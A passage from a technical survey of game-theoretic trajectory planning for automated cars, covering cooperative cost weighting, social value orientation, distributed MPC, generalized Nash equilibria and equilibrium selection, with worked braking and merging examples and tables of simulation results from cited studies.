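For weights strictly between 0 and 1, every solution is a *Pareto optimum*, a set of plans from which no car can gain unless another loses. Changing the weight gives different Pareto optima. In the braking example, with a weight of 0.6 on car 1, car 1 gives up 3.2 metres and car 2 gives up 4.8. Car 1's cost is then 14.2 and car 2's is 27.2, which is more than the 22.2 car 2 would have if both were selfish. Both cars do better than at the Nash equilibrium only if the weight lies between about 0.47 and 0.53; outside that range, one of them does better by not cooperating.

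In the merge, the weighted sum puts the ramp car first unless its weight is below 3/8. When it goes first, a payment from the ramp car worth between three and five seconds would leave both better off than if the main-road car had gone first. Road authorities could arrange such payments for route choice. *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a refundable toll that rewards human drivers for following the routes a central planner picks. The planner does not know in advance how different drivers will respond to the toll, so the controller learns this as it runs.

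Adding the objectives together also gives each car a reason to exaggerate its delay. If the main-road car reported that braking would delay it by six seconds instead of three, the sum for letting the ramp car in would be 6, and the main-road car would go first.

In *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compute the weights using the *Shapley value* instead of leaving them to the designer. The Shapley value averages what a member adds to a group over all the orders in which the members could join. Updating these values and estimates of human drivers' preferences during the manoeuvre raised the success rate of cooperation in mixed traffic. The team also tested the method in the field.

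#### Five cars behind a slow leader

Yao, Knoop and van Arem (2017), in *Optimizing traffic flow efficiency by controlling lane changes*, measured how the choice of objective affects the distribution of delay. They simulated a two-lane road on which the leader in the fast lane slows down for a while. Five cars further back may each move to the slow lane once and return once, at times chosen by the software. All other cars stay in their lanes. The researchers computed one solution in which each of the five minimizes its own delay, one in which the five minimize their combined delay, and one in which the five minimize the delay of all traffic. The delays below are in seconds, and those of the other vehicles are calculated by subtraction.

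| Delay of | No lane changes | Each car for itself | The five as a group | For all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 1,777 | 1,642 | 1,654 | 1,616 |
| The five controlled cars | 146 | 75 | 59 | 100 |
| All other vehicles | 1,631 | 1,567 | 1,595 | 1,516 |
| Car 12 | 35 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Car 32 | 22 | 13 | 13 | 25 |

Selfish lane changes save 135 seconds, compared with 161 seconds in the best solution for all traffic. On this road the difference is under 2 per cent of the total delay, but it is not shared evenly among the cars. Car 32 is three seconds slower in the solution for all traffic than if nobody had changed lanes, because it moves out and back before reaching the slow section, then drives through the congestion. Selfish cars merged into gaps of 54 metres on average, against 114 metres when they minimized everyone's delay, and overtook 11 vehicles each instead of about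 four.

The group of five saves 16 seconds compared with selfish driving, but everyone else loses 28. Cooperation among only some vehicles can therefore be worse for traffic as a whole than no cooperation. *Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles may not be strong* (2025) finds the same effect in route choice, where connected cars can form "exclusive clubs" that lengthen the journeys of human drivers and automated cars outside the club.

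Yao and colleagues treated cars as points that cannot collide and tested one traffic situation. They searched for the best plans with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the better candidates but may not find the best one. The 26-second difference between selfish driving and the best total may therefore be somewhat inaccurate, but the delays within the group differ by much larger proportions.

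### A dial between one's own cost and other people's

Drivers are rarely entirely selfish or entirely devoted to the common good. Psychologists describe where a person stands between these with *social value orientation*, which they measure by asking people to divide money between themselves and somebody else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues brought it to automated driving in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019). Each driver has an angle $\varphi$, and in terms of costs driver 1 minimizes

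$$\cos\varphi_1\,J_1+\sin\varphi_1\,J_2 .$$

At 0° only the driver's own cost counts, at 45° both drivers' costs count equally, and at 90° only the other driver's cost counts. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who will accept a higher cost to make the other worse off. The automated car estimates the angles of the drivers around it from how they move, then solves for the Nash equilibrium of the game with these blended objectives. Including the angles cut the error in predicting human trajectories by 25 per cent.

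In the braking example, the blended condition is $x=(1+\tan\varphi_1)(10-x-y)$, which gives these equilibria:

| Angle of car 1 | Angle of car 2 | Car 1 gives up | Car 2 gives up | Cost of car 1 | Cost of car 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 3.33 m | 3.33 m | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| 22.5° | 22.5° | 3.69 m | 3.69 m | 20.5 | 20.5 | 40.9 |
| 45° | 45° | 4 m | 4 m | 20 | 20 | 40 |
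| close to 90° | close to 90° | 5 m | 5 m | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 45° | 0° | 5 m | 2.5 m | 31.3 | 12.5 | 43.8 |

Two drivers at 45° reach the joint optimum as a Nash equilibrium, because each wants to minimize the sum of their costs. Two drivers at 22.5° recover nearly four fifths of the loss. Two nearly complete altruists do worse than two egoists, since each ignores the cost of its own braking. When a driver at 45° meets an egoist, its cost is two and a half times the egoist's, but their total is still slightly lower than that of two egoists.

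The last row describes a practical difficulty for a considerate automated car, because human drivers may learn that it always makes room. Even so, *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on route choice between parallel roads, in which even a small degree of altruism could significantly reduce the total cost. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) uses the same kind of angle at a bottleneck, but weighs the car's own delay against its *marginal social cost*, the extra delay that one more vehicle causes for everyone.

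### Reaching the joint optimum without a central computer

Control engineers had already faced the choice between separate and summed objectives in chemical plants, where many controllers each run one part of a connected process. Aswin Venkat, James Rawlings and Stephen Wright showed in 2005, in *Stability and Optimality of Distributed Model Predictive Control*, that it matters a great deal there. Controllers that exchange their plans but pursue their own objectives move towards a Nash equilibrium, if they settle at all, and can make the plant unstable. Their alternative, cooperation-based MPC, gives every controller the objective of the whole plant. Each round goes as follows:

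1. The controllers exchange their current plans.
2. Each one finds the plan for its own part that minimizes the total, holding the other plans fixed.
3. Each one moves only part of the way from its old plan to the new one.

The two braking cars start from their Nash plans of 3.33 metres each. In each round, both move halfway towards the plan that minimizes the total given the other's current plan. In the first round, that plan is 4.44 metres. If both adopted it in full, they would overshoot and the total would be 42.0. Moving halfway takes them to 3.89 metres and a total of 40.12, and the next round brings the total to 40.00.

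Each round's new joint plan is an average of joint plans. In each of these, only one controller has changed its plan, and the total is no higher than before. If the total is convex, it is no higher for the average either, so it cannot rise in any round. The controllers can therefore stop after any round and still have a usable plan. For linear dynamics, quadratic costs and separate limits on each controller's inputs, the rounds converge to the plan that a central computer would find.

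Collision avoidance breaks the averaging step. If the ramp car's old plan goes ahead of the main-road car and its new plan goes behind, the plan halfway between them puts the two cars side by side. *Distributed Model Predictive Control for Multi-Vehicle Autonomous Driving* (Vermeer, 2020) adapted cooperative MPC to a simulated highway and compared it with a central planner, with cars that exchange plans once per cycle, and with cars that take turns until they approach a Nash equilibrium. All three distributed methods needed extra constraints or a fixed order among the vehicles to keep the plans free of collisions.

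### Cooperative lane changes against human drivers

Most of the large improvements reported for cooperation are measured against human driving. Chen, Cassandras and Tahmasbi-Sarvestani (2019), in *Time and Energy-Optimal Lane Change Maneuvers for Cooperating Connected and Automated Vehicles*, studied a car changing lanes because of a slow vehicle ahead, and two cars in the next lane that open a gap for it. One objective combines the manoeuvre's duration with the energy the three cars use. They proved that the front car of the pair never needs to brake and the rear car never needs to accelerate.

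This can slow the rear car considerably. In one example, the manoeuvre takes 28 seconds and the rear car ends up 283 metres short of where its initial speed would have taken it. It would have lost part of that distance anyway, because it was approaching a slower car. The merging car ends up about 9 metres further along than it would have at its initial speed.

Chavez Armijos, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative Energy and Time-Optimal Lane Change Maneuvers with Minimal Highway Traffic Disruption*, called this approach selfish, since it minimizes the time of the manoeuvre and neglects the traffic behind. They added a measure of disruption,

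$$D_i=\gamma_x\,(\text{lost position})^2+\gamma_v\,(\text{deviation from the flow speed})^2,$$

and a weighted sum of $D_i$ over the three cars. The merging car examines the pairs of neighbours it could merge between and picks the pair with the least disruption. If even that pair exceeds a threshold, the cars take longer over the manoeuvre and try again.

The method was tested on a simulated two-lane highway 4 kilometres long, with a vehicle travelling in the right lane at 16 metres per second. The baseline was the human-driver model of a commercial traffic simulator.

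| Incoming vehicles per hour | Throughput, cooperative | Throughput, human | Time per lane change, cooperative | Time per lane change, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,017 | 975 | 6.0 s | 29.2 s |
| 3,000 | 1,251 | 1,155 | 6.1 s | 44.2 s |
| 4,000 | 1,350 | 1,170 | 6.3 s | 53.9 s |
| 5,000 | 1,380 | 1,185 | 6.5 s | 32.5 s |

Throughput rose by 4 per cent in the lightest traffic and 16 per cent in the densest. The average journey became 3.5 to 9.3 per cent shorter, even though the cooperating cars completed several times as many lane changes. Giving the front car of the pair no weight produced the highest throughput but slightly longer manoeuvres.

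The cooperative cars were all automated and connected, and the baseline cars were neither, so these gains combine the effects of quicker reactions, shared information and a common objective. They therefore don't measure the price of anarchy. Yao and colleagues changed only the objective and found a far smaller difference in total delay.

Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *FORESEE*, provide a closer comparison, because the cars in their baseline already weigh their neighbours' interests. The baseline is MOBIL, a widely used rule for lane changes. A car changes lane if

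$$\Delta a_{\text{own}}+p\,(\Delta a_{\text{old follower}}+\Delta a_{\text{new follower}})>0.2\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

where each $\Delta a$ is the acceleration that a car would gain, and $p$ is a politeness factor between 0 and 1. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues set $p=1$, so a car counts the two followers as much as itself. Even so, cars at moderate densities reached their desired speed only about a tenth of the time. Lowering the threshold produced more lane changes but no improvement, because many cars soon returned to their old lane.

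FORESEE adds radio messages from further down the road and uses them to sort vehicles into lanes by desired speed. In the simulations, average speed rose and cars stayed closer to their desired speeds, although they changed lanes less often. Politeness was already at its maximum, so much of the gain probably comes from accounting for vehicles further ahead, which a cost summed over only neighbouring vehicles leaves out.

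City streets add pedestrians, traffic lights and drivers who take no part in the agreement. In *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic*, Mertens and Buchholz (2025) plan manoeuvres for any mixture of connected and unconnected vehicles. They report higher throughput, shorter waits and fewer stopped vehicles with no loss of safety.

### Still one large, non-convex problem

Adding the vehicles' objectives together turns the game into a cooperative problem with one value function instead of $N$, but that function still depends on the joint state of all the vehicles. On a grid, this reduces memory by a factor of $N$, which does little to offset how much the table grows with each additional car.

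The sum also has more than one local minimum. In the merge, one has the ramp car in front and a total of 3, and another has the main-road car in front and a total of 5. A solver that starts with the main-road car in front will settle at 5, because every small change from there raises the total. Each order in which the cars can pass a conflict point may have its own local minimum. Cars that take turns improving the joint cost can also get stuck, as in Ladino and Wang's courtesy lane change.

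The lane-change methods avoid the full problem by solving it in stages. Chavez Armijos and colleagues first fix the merging car's trajectory and arrival time, then plan the motion of each candidate neighbour and compare the pairs. This is faster than optimizing the three cars together, but the result is the best only among plans that fit the merging car's fixed trajectory and arrival time. The hardest stage still took 611 milliseconds on average, and each of the others took about 85. Yao and colleagues optimized only ten numbers, two lane-change times for each of five cars, and one run took 660 seconds on average.

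## Collision avoidance as a shared constraint: generalized Nash equilibria (from 2017)

When two selfish cars had to open a ten-metre gap, they left it 3.33 metres too short, because each weighed the missing metres against its own braking. A third car that needs all ten metres cannot use that gap. A planner can instead make the gap, or the minimum distance between any two cars, a constraint on the cars' plans. The plans open to each car then depend on the other's plan, so the planner looks for a generalized Nash equilibrium (GNE).

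A limit also removes an arbitrary number from the model. The merge table counts a collision as 100 seconds lost, and with that number the cars have a mixed equilibrium in which they crash about once in 425 encounters. If the planner forbids collisions outright, this equilibrium disappears, because two cars that choose at random would sometimes land in the forbidden cell. The two equilibria in which one car goes first remain. But a limit can leave a car with no allowed plan, whereas a penalty would still leave it a least bad choice. For example, if one car can give up at most 6 metres and the other gives up only 2, nothing the first car does will produce a ten-metre gap.

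Economists developed the theory long before anyone applied it to cars. *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (Debreu, 1952) describes social systems in which the actions available to each agent depend on the actions of all the others. *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) gives conditions under which such a game has exactly one equilibrium of a certain kind. *Generalized Nash equilibrium problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007) surveys the properties of these games and the algorithms for solving them. By then, the model had spread from economics to many other fields. *A generalized Nash equilibrium approach for optimal control problems of autonomous cars* (Dreves and Gerdts, 2017) applied it to automated driving.

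Let $C$ be the set of joint plans that satisfy every constraint. A set of plans $u^*$ in $C$ is a GNE if, for every vehicle $i$,

$$J_i(u_i^*,u_{-i}^*)\le J_i(u_i,u_{-i}^*)\qquad\text{for every } u_i \text{ with } (u_i,u_{-i}^*)\in C .$$

Only the last condition differs from the ordinary Nash inequality. Under this condition, each car compares its plan only with alternatives that are still allowed given what the others do.

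### Every split is an equilibrium

Suppose car 1 minimizes $x^2$ and car 2 minimizes $y^2$, where $x$ and $y$ are the metres they give up, and the cars must now satisfy $x+y\ge10$. If car 2 gives up 8 metres, car 1 must give up at least 2, and giving up more would only increase $x^2$. If car 1 gives up 2, the best car 2 can do is give up 8. Neither car can improve its objective alone, so this split is a GNE. The same holds for every other split of the 10 metres, including those in which one car gives up all 10. This version therefore has infinitely many equilibria, whereas the earlier version, with a penalty for missing metres, had one.

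A *Lagrange multiplier* distinguishes between them. It is the price that a constraint imposes on a car, measured as the amount by which the car's cost would fall for each metre that someone took off the requirement. Car 1 minimizes $x^2+\sigma_1(10-x-y)$, where $\sigma_1$ is its multiplier, and car 2 does the same with $\sigma_2$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$2x=\sigma_1,\qquad 2y=\sigma_2,\qquad \sigma_i\ge0,\qquad \sigma_i\,(10-x-y)=0 .$$

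These are the *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions* of the example, and the last one sets each multiplier to zero unless the constraint binds. They don't require the two multipliers to be equal.

| Car 1 gives up | Car 2 gives up | Price for car 1 | Price for car 2 | Price for car 2 if its cost is $3y^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 8 m | 4 | 16 | 48 |
| 5 m | 5 m | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 7.5 m | 2.5 m | 15 | 5 | 15 |
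| 8 m | 2 m | 16 | 4 | 12 |

Rosen singled out the equilibrium at which all players have the same Lagrange multiplier for each shared constraint, called the *normalized* or *variational* equilibrium. With equal costs, it is the split of 5 and 5. If car 2's cost is $3y^2$, its multiplier is $6y$, and the two multipliers are equal when car 1's share is 7.5 and car 2's is 2.5.

Tripling car 2's cost halves the distance it gives up, even though car 2 ranks its options as before and the set of GNE is the same. Bongarti and Hintermüller (2025), in *Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, state the general rule, which goes back to Rosen. Multiplying the players' costs by positive weights leaves the set of GNE unchanged but generally moves the normalized equilibrium, unless the constraints don't couple the players. They call this *multiplier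 bias*. The normalized equilibrium therefore depends on how the cars' costs are scaled relative to each other, and a car gains by overstating its own cost, just as it does when the cars minimize the sum of their costs.

For given weights $r_i$, Rosen's condition for a single normalized equilibrium is that any two different joint plans $u$ and $v$ in the convex set $C$ satisfy

$$\sum_i r_i\Bigl[\nabla_{\!i}J_i(u)\cdot(v_i-u_i)+\nabla_{\!i}J_i(v)\cdot(u_i-v_i)\Bigr]<0,$$

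where $\nabla_{\!i}J_i$ is the rate at which player $i$'s cost changes with its own plan. In the braking example with equal weights, the left-hand side is $-2$ times the squared distance between the two plans, so the condition holds. Bongarti and Hintermüller extended the result to infinite-dimensional plans, such as controls that are functions of continuous time.

### One optimal control problem for all the cars

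Dreves and Gerdts gave each car its own optimal control problem, with differential equations for its motion, and coupled the problems through collision avoidance. They then rewrote the search for normalized equilibria as a single optimal control problem.

A second definition of the normalized equilibrium shows why this can work. A joint plan $\bar u$ is normalized if it solves

$$\min_{u\in C}\;\sum_i J_i(u_i,\bar u_{-i}).$$

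All the cars may change their plans at once, provided the new joint plan stays in $C$, but the formula evaluates each car's new plan against the others' old ones. In general, $\bar u$ appears in the problem it must solve. If each car's cost depends only on its own motion, $\bar u$ drops out, and the normalized equilibria are the joint plans in $C$ that minimize the sum of the costs. In the braking example, the normalized equilibrium is 5 and 5, which minimizes $x^2+y^2$.

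The single problem let Dreves and Gerdts prove that normalized equilibria exist even though collision avoidance is not convex. Their uniqueness result required convexity, which holds only in some traffic settings. For example, two identical cars that reach a crossing at the same moment have two equally good plans, one for each passing order, and both are normalized equilibria. If the allowed plans for each passing order form a convex set, a strictly convex total cost has at most one minimum in each set. There are then at most as many normalized equilibria as sets, which is consistent with the "limited number" that Dreves and Gerdts obtain in some cases.

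A computer has to replace continuous time with short steps, so they also examined what happens as the steps shrink. The computed positions and speeds converge strongly to those of the continuous problem, meaning the overall error goes to zero. The controls converge only weakly, so their averages over any interval settle down, but the computed acceleration may keep switching rapidly. A planner that sends these controls straight to the pedals might therefore need to smooth them.

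Dreves and Gerdts then used standard optimal control software to simulate a crossing with different vehicle models, and they call the results reasonable. According to Bundeswehr University Munich's *Cooperative Driving*, Gerdts's group also re-solves such problems in an MPC loop and is working towards running this on scale cars. The group uses dynamic programming, which calculates backward over a table, only when the problem has few enough dimensions.

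### When cars pick different equilibria

The cars in the braking example can crash even if both calculate every GNE correctly, because they may follow different equilibria, as when both cars go in the merge. If car 1 assumes the split of 2 and 8 while car 2 assumes 8 and 2, each gives up 2 metres, and the gap is 4 metres instead of 10. If each assumes the split that favours the other, both give up 8 metres, which opens a gap of 16 metres and raises each car's cost to 64 instead of 25.

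The normalized convention gives every car the same rule for choosing an equilibrium, so under Rosen's condition, cars that know one another's cost functions will compute the same plans. It also reduces computation, since each constraint needs one multiplier instead of one per car, and several authors describe the equal multipliers as fair. However, it does not always settle which car goes first, as in the example of the two identical cars at the crossing.

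It also excludes equilibria that may describe the players better. Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints*, give an example with three racing cars. Car 1 has one lane to itself and starts at position 0. Cars 2 and 3 share the other lane, with car 2 at 0.5 and car 3 ahead of it at 0.75. Each chooses a speed $v_i$ for one second, and car 2 may not pass car 3. Pustilnik, Loquercio and Borrelli (2025), in *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing*, write the costs, with $x_i$ for the final positions, as

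$$J_1=-x_1+x_2+\tfrac12v_1^2,\qquad J_2=-x_2+x_1+\tfrac12v_2^2,\qquad J_3=-x_1+x_2+\tfrac12v_3^2 .$$

Cars 1 and 2 compete with each other, and car 3 tries to help car 1. Car 1 drives to position 1 whatever the others do. Without car 3 in the way, car 2 would drive to 1.5. Car 3 gains nothing by moving, so it could stay at 0.75 and hold car 2 back.

Every outcome in which cars 2 and 3 finish together, anywhere from 0.75 to 1.5, is a GNE. At a common position $p$, the constraint's multiplier is $1.5-p$ for car 2 and $p-0.75$ for car 3. The multipliers are equal in the normalized equilibrium, which puts both cars at 1.125. There, car 3 uses effort to move out of the way, and car 2 beats car 1. Car 3 would do better by blocking at 0.75, where its cost would be $-0.25$ instead of about 0.20, but the equal multipliers make it share the burden of satisfying the constraint.

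Pustilnik and Borrelli reach the other equilibria by giving each car its own multiple of a common price. If car 2's price in the braking example is $\alpha$ times car 1's, the KKT conditions give

$$x=\frac{10}{1+\alpha},\qquad y=\frac{10\,\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1$ the cars split the metres equally, and with $\alpha=\tfrac14$ car 2 gives up only 2 metres, so a low $\alpha$ represents an aggressive car 2. With $\alpha=\tfrac13$ car 1 gives up 7.5 metres and car 2 gives up 2.5, the same result as tripling car 2's cost. For a full trajectory, all the cars' KKT conditions together form a *mixed complementarity problem*, which combines ordinary equations with pairs of quantities. Each pair here consists of a constraint's multiplier and its slack, and at least one of the two must be zero. Existing software solves the problem for each choice of $\alpha$ values.

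An outer optimization then picks the multiples that do best by a stated criterion. Pustilnik and Borrelli suggest the sum of all costs, the cost of one chosen player, or a property of the game such as average speed. In the three-car race, minimizing the sum selects the equilibrium at 0.75, where car 3 blocks. The nested optimization can be hard to solve in general. *Nonsmooth Optimization Reformulations Characterizing All Solutions of Jointly Convex Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Dreves and Kanzow, 2009) had already characterized all the equilibria of games with a convex shared set, so the main advantage of Pustilnik and Borrelli's method is that it runs on standard solvers.

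#### Racing against a normalized opponent

Pustilnik and colleagues tested the effect of aggressiveness in simulated two-second races between two small cars on an L-shaped track. Both cars planned one second ahead and replanned ten times a second. The trailing car had a top speed of 3 metres per second, against 2.85 for the leader, and won if it overtook the leader. When both cars computed the normalized equilibrium, the trailing car won 43 per cent of the races. When it assumed $\alpha=0.05$ while the leader still computed the normalized equilibrium, it won 54 per cent.

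The comparison uses 100 random starts, so if the two sets of races were independent, the 11-point difference is only about one and a half standard errors. The theorem behind the method also assumes convex constraints, but the constraint on the distance between two cars is not convex. In the race, a solution of the KKT conditions may therefore be only a local equilibrium, or not an equilibrium. On a curved track, the solutions jumped near $\alpha=10$ from the trailing car cutting into the corner first to the leader doing so.

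The two cars' plans did not belong to the same equilibrium, and the trailing car gained because its opponent replanned and made room. On a public road, two cars that both assumed $\alpha=0.05$ in their own favour would repeat the failure of the 4-metre gap. Pustilnik and colleagues write that a real-time planner would have to identify its opponent's aggressiveness and adjust to it.

#### Other rules for choosing

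In the 1980s John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed that players would settle on an equilibrium that is better for everyone than any other. Beck and Stein (2022), in *Semi-infinite models for equilibrium selection*, extended this idea to GNE and relaxed it to accept any equilibrium unless another is better for every player. The relaxed rule doesn't help divide the ten metres, because any change that spares one car burdens the other, so every split satisfies the rule.

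*How to Select a Solution in Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Dreves, 2018) models the search for a compromise. Each player starts from the outcome it would pick if it could choose for everyone, and the procedure gradually reduces the weight on that preference until it reaches a GNE. Under suitable assumptions, the result is unique. In the braking example with equal costs, a unique result that treats both cars alike must be 5 and 5.

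### Connected cars that settle on one price

Cars that can exchange messages don't have to guess which equilibrium the others have in mind. Liu, Lei and Yi (2024), in *A Semi-decentralized and Variational-Equilibrium-Based Trajectory Planner for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, use a roadside computer to bring them to the same one. They define a GNE as *interaction-fair* if, for each pair of cars that must avoid each other, both have the same price for the distance between them. They prove that in their model such a GNE is a normalized equilibrium. The planner works in rounds:

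1. The roadside computer determines from the cars' positions which pairs have to avoid each other.
2. Each car optimizes its own trajectory against its neighbours' latest plans. It pays the current price for coming too close, plus a penalty for the square of any violation.
3. Each car's price for a constraint rises if the new plans violate it and falls, at lowest to zero, if they leave slack.
4. The roadside computer replaces each pair's two prices with their average.
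5. The penalty becomes four times as heavy, and the cars return to step 2 until the violations are negligible or 40 rounds have passed.

Without the penalty term, a car in the braking example gives up half as many metres as the price. Suppose the cars start by giving up 2 and 8 metres, with prices of 4 and 16. At the average price, 10, each gives up 5. If both start at 2 metres, both prices are 4 and the gap is 6 metres short. Raising the price by one unit for each missing metre brings it to 10, so each car again gives up 5.

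Liu and colleagues ran 500 simulated trials in each of four situations at a two-lane intersection, with random starting positions and speeds of 5 to 15 metres per second. They compared their planner with ALGAMES, the solver of Le Cleac'h and colleagues, which each car ran separately without communication. A trial succeeded if all cars reached their goals without violating a constraint. *Agreement* is the share of cases in which a car's first control was close to what another car had predicted for it.

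| Situation | Success, roadside planner | Success, ALGAMES | Agreement, ALGAMES, successful trials | Agreement, ALGAMES, failed trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars driving straight | 100% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| Three cars driving straight | 100% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| Four cars driving straight | 100% | 97.0% | 99.1% | 95.7% |
| Three cars merging | 100% | 72.8% | 90.0% | 71.9% |

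The roadside planner reached full agreement in all four situations. For the merge, Liu and colleagues loosened ALGAMES's violation threshold for stopping a hundredfold, because none of its trials succeeded at the original threshold. Computing took less than a tenth of a second in every situation. When the number of cars driving straight rose from two to four, median computing time grew by 38 per cent for the roadside planner and by 291 per cent for ALGAMES.

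Agreement was lower in the failed trials, as one would expect from the selection problem. But the comparison changes several things at once. The roadside planner replaces the cars' motion and the collision constraints with linear approximations around a starting guess, while ALGAMES works with the nonlinear game. ALGAMES's lower success rate in the merge may therefore come partly from a harder numerical problem, and a bad plan could also cause disagreement instead of resulting from it. The linear constraint also tends to keep each car on the side of the other where the guess placed it, so averaging the multipliers divides the effort of avoiding a collision within one passing order but doesn't compare that order with others.

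The planner needs every car to have a radio link, and the timings don't include the time spent sending messages. Even if computing took no time, a plan that used all 40 rounds would fit into a tenth of a second only if each exchange finished within 2.5 milliseconds.

### Drivers whose costs nobody knows

Human drivers don't send prices to a roadside computer or know one another's cost functions, and there is little reason to think they solve for an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a car knows the others' objectives, which is one reason they rely on communication.

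Unknown costs are harder to infer when a game has many equilibria, because different costs and different equilibria can explain the same behaviour. Suppose an observer sees car 1 give up 7.5 metres and car 2 give up 2.5. Car 2's braking cost may be three times car 1's, with both drivers at the normalized equilibrium, or the costs could be equal and car 2 pushier, which puts them at a different equilibrium. Both explanations satisfy the KKT conditions, so a planner that learns costs by assuming normalized equilibria will mistake pushiness for a higher braking cost.

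One response is to replan quickly. Stanford University's *Game Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving*, which describes work with ALGAMES, reports a planner that re-solves the game more than 70 times a second. In the braking example, two cars that each expect to provide only a fifth of the missing distance are still short by 6 of the 10 metres after the first plan, 3.6 after the second, and less than one after the fifth. The gap opens, provided that the cars have enough road left and can brake harder as they run out of it. But replanning doesn't correct the belief that causes the delay, because in every new plan each car still expects the other to provide most of the missing distance.

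The other reply is to estimate the costs from behaviour. Evens, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2021), in *Learning MPC for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, assume that each human driver minimizes a cost of known form with unknown weights $\theta$. At each step their planner observes the driver's control $\hat u_t$ and looks for weights under which that control would have been the start of an optimal plan:

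$$\min_{\theta,\,u,\,y}\;\bigl\lVert\nabla_u\mathcal L(u,y;\theta)\bigr\rVert^2+\lVert\theta-\hat\theta_t\rVert_{\Xi}^2\qquad\text{with } u_0=\hat u_t .$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the Lagrangian, the objective plus the constraints weighted by the multipliers $y$. Its gradient is zero at an optimal plan, so the first term measures how badly the weights explain the driver's behavior. The second term, weighted by $\Xi$, keeps the new estimate close to the previous one $\hat\theta_t$, since driving style should change slowly.

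In the simulation, a car tries to merge between two others before it reaches a parked vehicle. The driver behind the gap is either courteous or stubborn, and the stubborn one puts 500 times as much weight on keeping its preferred distance to the car in front. The merging car replans every 0.2 seconds and starts with a right or a wrong belief about this driver. The total cost below covers the whole run, and the overlap score measures the worst intrusion of one car into the other's rectangle. The planner tolerates overlap scores up to 0.01.

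| Driver behind the gap | Merging car's first belief | Total cost, belief fixed | Total cost, learning | Worst overlap, belief fixed | Worst overlap, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | Courteous | 36.18 | 36.17 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Courteous | Stubborn | 74.55 | 35.96 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Stubborn | Courteous | 125.50 | 44.47 | 3.667 | 0.009 |
| Stubborn | Stubborn | 44.12 | 44.13 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

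The third row also tests the first reply. The merging car replanned five times a second but still drove into another driver's space because it kept expecting that driver to yield. With learning, the overlap fell within the tolerance. When the car wrongly expected a courteous driver not to yield, it was safe but slow, giving up the gap and merging behind that driver. Planning and learning together fit within the 0.2-second cycle.

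The estimated weights generally did not converge to the true ones, although the car drove much better with the estimates. Evens and colleagues used only the latest observation for each update, and many combinations of weights and future plans can explain a single action. A longer history would rule out more of these combinations but require more computation.

The driver in these simulations minimized exactly the kind of cost function that the planner assumed and knew the merging car's cost function perfectly. The test therefore shows that a planner can cope with unknown weights, but not how it would perform with people who don't minimize any such function. The 2026 field test by Fang and colleagues is closer to real traffic, but their method updates the Shapley weights together with its estimates of drivers' preferences, so its better success rate doesn't show how much the estimates alone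 contribute.

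## Splitting the game by vehicle: taking turns, dropping players, averaging over many (2017 to 2026)

Even a planner that knows every driver's cost still faces $N$ coupled problems. *Iterated best response* gets around this by starting from a guess. The planner writes down a plan for every vehicle, re-optimizes one vehicle's plan while holding the others fixed, moves on to the next vehicle, and continues until no plan changes. In round $k+1$, vehicle $i$ computes

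$$u_i^{k+1}=\arg\min_{u_i}\;J_i\bigl(u_1^{k+1},\dots,u_{i-1}^{k+1},\,u_i,\,u_{i+1}^{k},\dots,u_N^{k}\bigr),$$

subject to its own limits and to the minimum distance from the paths that the others currently plan.

Each reply is a planning problem for one vehicle among obstacles that move along known paths. For six unicycle cars, a round consists of six problems with four state variables each, instead of one game with 24. The vehicles can reply in parallel, each to the plans of the previous round, so that six computers finish a round in the time one problem takes. If no plan changes during a round, every plan is a best reply to the rest and the plans form a Nash equilibrium, but the plans may never stop changing.

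### When taking turns works

In the braking example, where two cars share the task of opening a ten-metre gap, each car's best reply is to contribute half of the distance the other leaves. If car 2 starts by planning to contribute nothing, the replies are as follows.

| Reply | Car | Gives up | Distance from the equilibrium of 3.33 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car 1 | 5 m | +1.67 m |
| 2 | Car 2 | 2.5 m | −0.83 m |
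| 3 | Car 1 | 3.75 m | +0.42 m |
| 4 | Car 2 | 3.125 m | −0.21 m |

Every reply halves the error and reverses its sign, so after ten replies it is about 3 millimetres.

Now let $x$ and $y$ be the distances by which two cars shift sideways, positive to the left, and let the costs be $(x-2y)^2$ for car 1 and $(x+y)^2$ for car 2. Car 1's best reply is $x=2y$, twice car 2's shift in the same direction, and car 2's is $y=-x$, an equal shift in the opposite direction. Only $(0,0)$ satisfies both. If car 2 starts at 1, car 1 replies with 2, car 2 with −2, car 1 with −4, car 2 with 4, and the shifts double in every round. If neither car can shift by more than 4, the shifts stop growing but cycle through 4, −4, −4 and 4 forever.

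When the best replies of two cars are straight lines, taking turns converges if the product of their slopes lies between −1 and 1. It therefore converges in the braking example, where the product is $\tfrac14$, but not in the sideways one, where it is −2. Smaller steps can help. If both cars in the sideways example move only halfway to their best replies at the same time, they spiral in to $(0,0)$, and the distance to that point shrinks by about 13 per cent per round on average.

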